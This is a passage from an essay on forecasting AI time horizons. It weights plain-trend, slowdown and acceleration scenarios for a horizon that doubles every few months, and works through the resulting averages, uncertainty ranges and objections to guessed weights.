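### Three years at a four-month doubling

Suppose the time horizon is 32 hours and doubles every four months, which is close to METR's recent estimates. If the trend continues unchanged, the horizon doubles nine times in three years. In the slowdown scenario, the growth rate halves after the first year, so the horizon doubles three times in that year and three more times over the next two, for a total of six. In the acceleration scenario, AI help with research shortens the doubling time to three months from the start, so the horizon doubles twelve times. The weights below are illustrative, and a working year is 2,000 hours.

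| Scenario | Weight | Doublings in six months | Doublings in three years | Horizon after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain line | 50% | 1.5 | 9 | 8 working years |
| Slowdown | 30% | 1.5 | 6 | 1 working year |
| Acceleration | 20% | 2 | 12 | 65 working years |

The weighted average is 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 12 = 8.7 doublings, or 416-fold growth, compared with 512-fold on the plain line. Averaging the doublings matters because averaging the multiples gives 1,094-fold growth, three quarters of which comes from the scenario with the lowest weight.

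The limits and the acceleration nearly cancel, so the centre of the forecast moves by only 0.3 doublings, but its range widens far more. If each scenario alone would typically be off by 1.5 doublings, spreading the weight over all three raises the typical error to 2.6 doublings. The chance of reaching a horizon of about four working years, which takes eight doublings, then falls to 60%, from 75% on the plain line alone.

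Over six months, the plain line and the slowdown scenario both give 1.5 doublings and a horizon of about 91 hours, because the limit has not yet taken effect. Someone planning for next summer therefore does not need to settle whether chips will run short in 2028. The acceleration scenario gives 128 hours, so the open question for the next few months is whether progress will be faster than the line.

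The agreement also means that measurements of time horizons can't show for a year whether the slowdown is coming, so the forecaster has to watch drivers such as capital spending and orders for memory. Time horizons can give evidence about acceleration, but only slowly, because the measurements are noisy. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned 3.6 doublings. With that much noise, a single result exactly on the accelerated line should raise that scenario's weight from 20% to only 22% if it comes after six months, and to 31% if it comes after a year.

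Better measurements would speed this up, but they are hard to get. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and uses estimates for the rest. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their November update that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

### Bending the line too early

Defenders of trend lines will object that people asked to list limits under this procedure will find some and wrongly predict a slowdown, as experts did with optical lithography and solar costs. Blending trends can also go wrong. Cotra's January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year gave too much weight to the slow long-run trend. Weighting the slow trend's 20 hours and the fast trend's 48 hours equally on a logarithmic scale would have given about 31 hours, which is better but probably still too low.

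This is a good objection to a list that contains only limits. If the forecaster in the example drops the acceleration scenario and keeps the other two in proportion, the average after three years falls to 7.9 doublings, which gives less than half the plain line's value. The procedure therefore also has the forecaster consider what could push growth up.

Armstrong and Collopy's results suggest a further safeguard: leaving out any limit whose effect is unclear. This would allow a scenario for a chip shortage with a date and a budget behind it, but not for a general feeling that things can't go on like this. Keeping some weight on the plain line also helps, because it allows for replacements for the limited drivers that nobody has thought of yet.

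Refusing to consider limits can also lead to wrong forecasts. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* acknowledges that South Korea's falling birth rate may have levelled off in 2025, as United Nations demographers had repeatedly predicted for such countries. It also reports that forecasters who study AI's dynamics closely expect developers to keep scaling at the current rate for another few years. Those forecasters name limits without predicting an early slowdown.

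### Guessed weights

Critics can also say that the weights are guesses presented as a method. Bates and Granger could calculate theirs from a record of past forecast errors. Nobody has such a record for AI slowdown scenarios, so a weight of "30%" is a judgment, and using it in a calculation doesn't make it sounder.

That is true, but a forecaster who refuses to state weights still has some. Extending the line and stopping there puts 100% on one scenario, which is also a guess and a more extreme one. Stated weights at least let other people substitute their own:

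| Weights (plain / slowdown / acceleration) | Doublings in six months | Doublings in three years | Chance of a four-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 1.60 | 8.7 | 60% |
| 30 / 60 / 10 | 1.55 | 7.5 | 38% |
| 40 / 10 / 50 | 1.75 | 10.2 | 81% |

The choice of weights barely matters for the six-month forecast, where the highest and lowest results differ by about 15%, but after three years they differ more than sixfold.

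Equal weights have done well in other fields, and here they give nine doublings, the same as the plain line. But they still depend on the forecaster's judgment, because the result changes with how the scenarios are listed. If the forecaster splits the slowdown into a shortage of money and a shortage of memory, each with the same effect on growth as the original, equal weights on the four scenarios give 8.25 doublings, though nothing about the world has changed.

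A few more years of results would not necessarily show whose weights were best, either. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) found that variation in the underlying forecasts can easily hide the effect of even large differences in the weights, so it is hard to tell two sets of weights apart by testing their accuracy. The studies behind that finding used long runs of data, whereas a three-year AI forecast yields one outcome. A forecaster asked about a four-year horizon would therefore do better to report that reasonable weights give a chance anywhere from 38% to 81%, and to say which driver the answer depends on, than to defend the 60% figure.
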